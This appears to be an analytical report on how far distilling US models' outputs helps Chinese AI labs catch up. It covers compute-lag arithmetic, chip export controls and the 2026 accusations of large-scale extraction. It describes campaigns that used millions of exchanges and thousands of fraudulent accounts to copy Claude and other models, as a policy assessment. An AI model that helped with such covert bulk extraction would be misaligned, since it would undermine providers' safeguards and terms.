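Inventing better algorithms probably doesn't meet the condition. A company with few chips does have a reason to try risky ideas, since ruining a small training run wastes less compute than ruining a large one. DeepSeek, for example, devised the method used to train R1-Zero, which compares the model's attempts with one another. But testing whether an idea still works at scale takes chips, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind most current language models), also bring larger gains in larger runs. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000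 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying helps leaders as well as laggards, because leaders read their poorer rivals' papers and download their open models. It can also be incomplete. The academic system RoseTTAFold, with perhaps half the compute of AlphaFold 2, scored 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Ho doubts that such copying makes up for a ten-fold gap. He notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could simply copy the leaders' methods.

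Laggards can save money by waiting, an option leaders don't have. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (practice settings in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task). Sellers often offer the same material more widely and at much lower prices some months later, so a laggard can wait and spend the difference elsewhere. The article calls all such gains "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to escape the wind.

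Distillation also favours the laggard, since leaders use it mostly to make cheaper versions of abilities they have already paid for.

### Several-fold or ten-fold

Ho's guess that distillation saves several-fold compute, though probably not ten-fold, rests on three comparisons, and each measures something different.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen models shows the largest savings. Epoch AI finds that to get the same scores without distillation, a model would need several times as much pretraining compute on the science test GPQA and several orders of magnitude more on the MATH problems. This difference suggests that reasoning traces help far more on some tests than on others, so neither figure can be used as a measure of general ability. Ho describes the method as distillation with access to the teacher's probabilities, whereas DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning on written answers.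 If the paper is right, a customer could do the same with any model that shows its reasoning.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also notes, but it was only one part of their method, so Ho treats six-fold as an upper bound on its contribution. Distillation's contribution might exceed that bound, because the models that Olmo 3 beat may also have trained on distilled data, in which case the comparison would hide part of the reduction in tokens.

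Ho's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, though, and a rival wouldn't have OpenAI's full access to the larger models. Having fewer parameters also saves money mainly when a company runs the model for customers, so it doesn't directly measure how much training compute a laggard saves.

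The answers used for distillation are cheap. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill R1 would cost $40,000, and the 100 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have taken from Claude would cost $1 million. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* said the attraction was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly. For instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model.

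A large model is still expensive even if the answers it learns from cost little, and the students trained on those 4 billion tokens had at most 70 billion parameters. A several-fold saving seems a fair estimate for broad ability, where nobody has shown a ten-fold saving. Savings on a narrow skill can be far larger.

### How a compute gap becomes a lag in months

The following example is an illustration with round numbers. Suppose that the leader's compute grows 5-fold a year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so that its effective compute grows 15-fold. The laggard has a tenth as much and grows at the same rate. It reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown ten-fold. If distillation multiplies the laggard's effective compute by $s$, and $g$ is the yearly growth, the lag in months is

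$$L = 12 \cdot \frac{\ln(G/s)}{\ln g}$$

With $G = 10$, $g = 15$ and no distillation ($s = 1$), the lag is $12 \times 2.30/2.71$, or about 10 months. The table gives the lag for other values, including the six-fold saving that Ho takes from Olmo 3 as an upper bound.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | No distillation | Three-fold saving | Six-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (5 from compute, 3 from algorithms) | 10.2 months | 5.3 months | 2.3 months |
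| 30-fold (5 from compute, 6 from algorithms) | 8.1 months | 4.2 months | 1.8 months |

Distillation saves a laggard $12 \ln s / \ln g$ months, regardless of the size of the gap. With 15-fold annual growth ($g = 15$), a three-fold saving ($s = 3$) saves about five months. Faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the compute gap, but it shortens the lag because the laggard can make up that gap sooner.

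The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which had funding from Google DeepMind, gives estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a far higher rate for followers, who only have to reach a level others have already reached. At 60× per year instead of 3×, the ten-fold gap would amount to about five months before any allowance for distillation. A commenter on the post thinks 60 is too high and 3 too low. Estimates from benchmark scores can also include gains from distillation, so applying a three-fold saving to them would count those gains twice.

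The example assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, and that distillation makes all of the laggard's compute equally more effective, although distilled answers mainly help with post-training. It also assumes that the laggard's algorithms are as good as the leader's, which favors the laggard because leaders keep some of theirs secret. It treats a gap in total spending as a gap in training compute. Finally, it assumes that both companies' compute grows equally fast, which export controls could make false for China.

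The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reached a similar result from a larger compute gap. According to ChinaTalk, IFP puts the compute of the leading US companies at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. It expects this gap to produce a lead of about 13 months, which distillation shortens by about 6.5 months. By the formula above, a 16-fold gap corresponds to a 13-month lag if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Halving that lag takes a four-fold saving in compute, because 4 is the square root of 16.

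IFP's estimate is therefore close to Ho's "several-fold", but the two aren't independent, since IFP also calibrated its figure on DeepSeek's R1 experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk's writer suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because it also includes cheaper data, leaked ideas and theft.

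### Release dates set a floor

A laggard that learns from a model's answers also has to wait until the model goes on sale. Let $h$ be the time between the leader finishing a model and releasing it, $q$ the time the laggard spends collecting answers, and $r$ the time it spends training. The lag between the two finished models is then at least

$$L_{\min} = h + q + r$$

In the earlier example of a leader that finishes a model in January and a laggard that matches it in August, these were three months, one month and three months. The laggard can shorten $q$ and $r$. If it already has a pretrained base model, it may need only weeks of post-training, and it can start before it has collected every answer. But only the leader controls $h$. ChinaTalk's writer guesses that holding back models internally adds about two months to the US lead. With two months of holding, one of collecting and six weeks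 of training, the laggard would be at least four and a half months behind.

The gap between release dates understates this lag. In the January-to-August example, the leader finishes its model seven months before the laggard, but the two releases are only four months apart if the laggard releases its model at once. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between US and Chinese models is also measured between release dates.

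The floor on the lag can matter more than the compute saved. In the illustration, a three-fold saving cut the lag to about five months, but if the floor is seven months, the laggard stays seven months behind, and better copying saves money but not time. This holds only for abilities that the laggard must learn from that particular model. Otherwise, it could train on an older model's answers and pay for its own reinforcement learning to go further.

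Learning only from released models also can't produce an overtake. Let $F(t)$ be the ability of the best model that the leader has finished by time $t$, and $S(t)$ that of the student. The student can have learned only from models that the leader finished at least $L_{\min}$ earlier. If it is no better than its teachers and the leader keeps improving, then

$$S(t) \le F(t - L_{\min}) < F(t)$$

Some experts compare Chinese companies to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, Hindustan Times reports. If the leading model stopped improving, a student model trained on its answers would catch up and get no further. A student sometimes beats its teacher on a test, as when Anthropic's Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus, but that takes further training or better data in addition to the teacher's answers.

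Catching up through distillation could also help a laggard overtake the leader. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute needs an original idea worth more than ten-fold compute to pass the leader. If distillation cuts the compute it needs three-fold, an idea worth a little over three-fold would be enough. The laggard can also use the saved compute for experiments, which improves its chances of finding such an idea, or it may get more chips. Epoch AI thinks ten-fold ideas are rare, with reasoning models a possible exception, and those came from OpenAI, which has a lot of compute. A laggard that publishes its idea or its weights also lets the leader copy it, so its lead might not last long.

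### What the laggard still has to buy

Distillation does not remove a laggard's need for pretraining. By the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one training pass over R1's 800,000 answers takes a 32-billion-parameter student about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took $4 \times 10^{24}$, some five thousand times as many. The student needs so few only because it starts from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already pretrained. A company aiming at the frontier can also start from someone else's open base model, but that model limits how far it can go. Otherwise it has to pretrain a larger one.

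A laggard also has to pay for experiments. It can't learn from a rival's answers which data mixtures and training settings failed, and a recipe that works for one model may not suit another. MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on experiments suggests that access to strong public models hasn't removed this cost.

US companies now devote more than half their computing resources to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Distilled answers let a laggard skip some of this work. To go further, it needs its own training environments, software that runs thousands of attempts at once, and chips to generate those attempts. The environments get cheaper if it waits, but it still has to generate the attempts itself.

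Serving users also takes chips for as long as the model is on sale. Distillation can help, because a small student costs less to run than a large teacher. A laggard can also release its weights and let other companies run the model, but those companies then collect much of the revenue. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, Chinese models handle 46.4 percent of all tokens and US models 35.7 percent. Anthropic handles 14.8 percent of the tokens but receives more than half of the money spent there.

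Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and summarised by Inc. Russia. If Epoch AI's comparison counts the same costs, MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than about $730 million. Anthropic has since committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over roughly ten years, which averages about seven times its 2025 spending each year. It must pay about 80 percent of that commitment whether or not it uses the capacity.

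Revenue pays for some of this, and the gap in revenue is wider. Exame cites September 2026 estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, which put annualised revenue (the latest month multiplied by twelve) at $65 billion for Anthropic, $800 million for MiniMax and $500 million for DeepSeek. Zhipu told investors its figure was $1.8 billion. MiniMax and Zhipu therefore depend much more than Anthropic on investors to pay for their next models.

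Large Chinese technology groups have more money than these startups. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion in 2026 capital spending by five US companies, against $102 billion by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The US total is about seven and a half times the Chinese one, a smaller ratio than IFP's sixteen, though both totals include facilities that serve ordinary cloud customers. Money alone hasn't been enough in the United States either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies able to spend the billions that a leading model now costs, and judges that the spending isn't bringing three of them success.

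### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known claim that a laggard can avoid these costs comes from DeepSeek. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it later built R1, had cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. When R1 came out a month later, many people took this figure as the price of catching up with the United States. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

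DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips, which the calculation treated as rented by the hour. MiniMax and Zhipu spent far more on experiments than on final training runs, and DeepSeek's real budget was probably many times the headline figure. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

The final run does seem to have used little compute for its results. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The figure for OpenAI's o1 is about $4 \times 10^{25}$, but Ho calls it a speculative guess, and it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Some of the tenfold difference comes from DeepSeek building its model later. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the illustration above, a model finished seven months after GPT-4o would need only about half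 the compute for the same ability. DeepSeek's own engineering probably explains part of the rest.

Distillation is a weak explanation for DeepSeek's low training cost. The $5.6 million figure covers mostly pretraining, which needs trillions of tokens, and a rival's answers can replace few of them. Some text from OpenAI's models reached the pretraining data through the web and may have improved its quality, but nobody has measured by how much. DeepSeek added the reasoning skill afterwards, and R1-Zero showed that a model can learn most of it without a teacher. OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek copied its models could be true even if the copying did little to lower the $5.6 million figure.

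### Chip access after the November 2026 rule

China's supply of chips determines whether its companies can do the work that copying doesn't save them. Chinese companies have rented more and more computing capacity in Southeast Asia since Washington introduced controls on advanced chips in October 2022, according to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

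US policy on selling China chips below the top tier has tightened and then loosened. CNA's *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* reported that the White House decided in November 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling the B30A, a reduced version of its latest chips. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review of export licences for the Nvidia H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. CNA also reported Chinese guidance that new data centres with state funding may use only Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete must remove foreign ones.

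On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Since 19 November, a new rule on remote access has required exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.

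The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to the combined total of sites that share a workload. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

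Exporters must also check who a data centre's customers are. This requirement covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions such as some US-owned operations in the first five. BIS reviews applications case by case, so these exports are not banned outright.

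By a rough calculation, 750 H100 chips would need about five months to repeat R1's training, but less than a day to make one pass over 100 billion tokens of distilled data with a model of R1's size. This uses Epoch AI's estimate of the computation R1's training took and assumes that each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. A Chinese company could therefore fine-tune on a rival's answers without a licence, but it would have trouble pretraining a frontier model or running large-scale reinforcement learning on capacity below the limit.

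How much this slows China depends on how much compute it rented. Singh reports that IFP expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At the illustrative growth rate of 15-fold a year, losing a quarter would set China back by a little over a month, and losing a third by almost two. Individual companies may be set back far more than this average, because the chips abroad include some of the best. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

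Slower growth in compute would do more damage than a single loss. If Chinese companies' compute tripled each year while the leaders' grew fivefold, a tenfold gap would become nearly 17-fold after one year and 28-fold after two. That two-year increase would almost cancel a threefold saving from distillation.

The first reports since the rule point to some disruption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and DeepSeek is trying to move its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. The article also describes unused capacity in Asian data centres, which suggests that some of the rented computing has already stopped.

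Congress may tighten the controls further. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that, as of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, though the House version had no comparable provision. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, cleared a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January.

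## Reports of large-scale copying by rival developers

The savings worked out above matter only if laggards collect a leader's answers in bulk. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, three US agencies and two House committees accused Chinese companies of doing so. Google reported a similar campaign without naming a culprit, and Reuters found Chinese researchers describing the practice in their own papers. The evidence of bulk collection is fairly convincing, because the accusers name companies and give counts, and the Chinese papers partly support their claims. There is much less evidence that copying explains the strength of Chinese models.

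### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic counted

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about copying soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to Taipei Times (2026), which cites Bloomberg. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reports that in April 2025 the House Select Committee on China found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful techniques to take from American models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to free-ride on US developers.

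Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes part of the memo, in which OpenAI wrote that over the past year Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces to generating synthetic data, cleaning data on a large scale and training their models on preferences between answers. The quoted passages don't give the number of requests, accounts or tokens, so outsiders have no figure to check. OpenAI's account still deserves some weight because the company can see its own logs.

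Google published a complaint on the same day, describing a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that Google did not say who was behind the campaign.

On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. By that count, MiniMax made almost four fifths of the requests and DeepSeek less than one percent. Anthropic did not say when any of the three campaigns began or ended, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

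The three companies asked Claude for different things. MiniMax's requests concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot's also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek asked for reasoning across many tasks, grades for other answers, and harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics. It also had Claude write out a line of reasoning for answers that were already complete. Such text is a plausible reconstruction of how somebody might reach the answer, and it provides less than the actual reasoning trace would.

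Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence by comparing network addresses and request metadata, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. These claims are specific enough for the accused companies to try to rebut, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports export controls and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

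Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is good evidence that MiniMax valued the newest model's answers. Anthropic could follow the campaign from the first requests to the finished product, so it was in a better position than anyone to estimate what the data had contributed, but it published no estimate.

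In April the White House made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic's next disclosure, a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, was larger. It attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. The operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day over the 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account. One programmer working with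 an AI assistant could easily make that many, so Anthropic's case depends on its evidence that the accounts acted together.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October summary by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, puts the total at more than 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. SCSP warns that these are Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and that the figures for the four companies cover different periods. It treats the figures as lower bounds because Anthropic gave each count as "more than" a number.

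The counts could be too high as well. Anthropic mentions one network of over 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so the two had to be separated. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese programmer who only wants help with a bug may also use a fraudulent account. According to the US agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software work. Requests like these are advice, and a plain count of exchanges doesn't distinguish them from distillation.

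### The agencies' advisory and China's replies

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September is broader than any company's disclosure. It names six Chinese companies and four US model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok). The agencies trace DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024 and Moonshot's to at least mid-2025. They accuse Alibaba of using Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's software engineering and customer-service dialogue. They also accuse StepFun, a Shanghai company, of using Claude and GPT models until early 2026 for its Step 4 model. Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's summary, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

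The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They put the total at "billions of tokens" over "millions" of exchanges. That is a lot for fine-tuning but very little beside the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so the total is about as consistent with distillation being a supplement as with it being the core. Neither Help Net Security nor SecureWorld's detailed article, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions any test of how much the data improved a Chinese model.

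SecureWorld finds a similar weakness in the statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the state directed anyone. The advisory also partly restates the companies' own reports. For example, its account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches what Anthropic had published in February. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't release.

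DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies use everywhere, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying US companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models. It objected to the geographical restrictions in US companies' user agreements and threatened countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

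The Commerce Ministry defended the practice in general and did not address particular accounts, figures or companies. Its point about double standards is fair with respect to the technique, since American developers do train on the outputs of Chinese models. But those models are mostly open-weight, so using them does not require a fraudulent account. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told US officials that they were open to acting against conduct amounting to intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

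American officials also disagree about how worried to be. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The agencies see the copying as a threat to US technological leadership. Both could be right if copying lets Chinese developers narrow the gap but not take the lead.

### Which DeepSeek models the agencies could mean

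The agencies list twelve US models as sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, as Tim Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress told a House committee, but most of the listed models came out later. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so these three also came out after the agencies' period.

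However, DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for several updates, so the agencies may have meant the whole series. The table shows each release with the listed models that had been out for at least three weeks by then, a generous allowance for collecting answers and training on them.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed US models newly available as teachers |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
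| R1 | January 2025 | none |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI sold no products under two of the names on the agencies' list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". They could refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Leaving those two entries aside, V3.2 is the only release late enough to have been trained on output from every model on the list. The updated R1 of May 2025 could have been trained on output from Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, but very unlikely on output from Claude Sonnet 4, which had been released only six days earlier.

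The MiniMax entry supports this looser reading. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which had come out in October. They probably meant the later M2 updates there too. The Moonshot entry is odd for a different reason, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away as an open-weight model.

If the agencies did mean whole series, the DeepSeek list is plausible but has little bearing on the two releases that made the company famous. The only listed models whose outputs could have been used to train the original R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. They could have helped with chat, writing and general knowledge, but none was a reasoning model, and GPT-4o was far behind R1 on AIME. The list omits OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale by then and was the obvious source of reasoning data. OpenAI may still be right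 that DeepSeek copied from it before January 2025, but the advisory adds little to that older accusation.

### The House report and the Chinese documents

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November 2026. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models, and had requested documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models, so their documents are a good source on price and performance but a poor one on how the models gained their capabilities.

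The committees cite federal investigations as evidence of the copying and list the September advisory among the research they drew on. The advisory repeats some of what Anthropic reported in February, so the three documents share part of their evidence and are not fully independent. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may know more than they have published.

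The same finding offers a second explanation for China's progress. The committees say that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labelling companies. This weakens an argument in CNAS's paper, which notes that China has few companies selling expert-made training data and practice tasks and takes this as a sign that Chinese developers get such data by distillation. They could also be buying it from the United States. A separate report by the House Select Committee on China lists stolen model capabilities as one of four Western supplies that a competitive Chinese AI industry can't do without, along with chipmaking equipment, advanced memory, and US chips rented through other countries. That claim is easier to defend than the new report's because it leaves open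 how much each supply contributes.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents written by Chinese organisations. The papers that The Straits Times describes date from November 2024 to February 2026. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents solving programming problems together, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found companies building software to automate the process, and specialist workers who prepare the material. Alibaba, Meituan and the university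 did not respond to requests for comment.

These papers are the strongest evidence that the practice is routine, because the developers described their own copying and had no reason to exaggerate it. The Alibaba paper also lends some support to the US agencies' accusation that the company trained Qwen models on GPT outputs. But the papers describe small and mid-sized models learning particular skills. The earliest paper used answers from OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, while the two later ones used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were no longer the best available. Companies don't publish a list of what they used to train their flagship models.

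In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy for AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation, mainly to make models cheaper to run in factories. Reuters found no government document that tells companies to distill American models. In recent months Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output, so the regulator had probably not given them clear instructions.

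### Why exchanges are a poor measure of training data

Converting the exchanges that Anthropic counted into tokens helps show whether the amounts could matter. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the whole fine-tuning set of DeepSeek's R1. It concludes that even when split among the three companies, the total is orders of magnitude larger than that set.

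An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 set. The actual division was far from equal. The table applies Lambert's rate to each company's count, assuming their exchanges were similar in length.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
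| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |
| Alibaba-linked operators | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion | 42 to 113 times |

By this conversion, DeepSeek's share is smaller than the fine-tuning set of its own model, while the Alibaba-linked operators collected enough for dozens of such sets. These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's figure of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax is a little below the range in the table. Read literally, the advisory's reference to a few billion tokens over a few million exchanges would mean only about a thousand tokens each. That phrase is probably too loose to calculate from, but it shows how little anyone outside the providers knows about the length of these exchanges.

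Even an exact token count would not show how much training data the companies obtained. The count may include the customer's requests as well as Claude's answers, and coding requests often contain long files the customer already had. A careful developer also discards many of the answers. Some exchanges produce grades or new practice tasks, which a student model never imitates. DeepSeek made many requests of this kind, so its count may understate how useful they were.

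More data also brings smaller and smaller gains, as Thinking Machines Lab found when it trained a student model on written answers. MiniMax made about 87 times as many requests as DeepSeek, but it probably got far less than 87 times the benefit.

The US agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek took through distillation. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the estimated tokens in DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would have cost between $14,000 and $38,000. Answers from OpenAI and other providers would add to that, but DeepSeek would have needed 100 billion tokens to add a million dollars. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean what US companies spent on building the teacher models, though DeepSeek never claimed to include that.

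### Do the heaviest copiers have the strongest models?

Among the three companies in Anthropic's February disclosure, heavier copying did not go with stronger models, which suggests that copying is not their main source of strength. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges, at 150,000, but makes some of China's most powerful models. He suggests that those exchanges may be closer to the ordinary distillation that Elon Musk acknowledged at xAI than to an industrial campaign. Moonshot had about a quarter as many exchanges as MiniMax, yet its Kimi K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, according to SCSP, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

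The comparison is suggestive, but four companies are too few to establish a trend, and the count is a bad measure of how much each one distilled from American models. It includes only the distillation from Claude that Anthropic detected, while the US agencies say that DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok. Kimi K3 came out after the February disclosure, and if Moonshot trained it on Claude Fable 5, as the agencies claim and Lambert doubts, the February figure leaves out that data. DeepSeek could also have benefited indirectly, since CNAS notes that Chinese developers can freely distill from one another once one of them has acquired an American model's skills.

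A deeper problem with reading the counts this way is that a company with weak models has more reason to copy than one with strong models. MiniMax may have asked Claude for 13 million answers because it was behind. In that case, the raw comparison would make copying look useless even if it helped a great deal.

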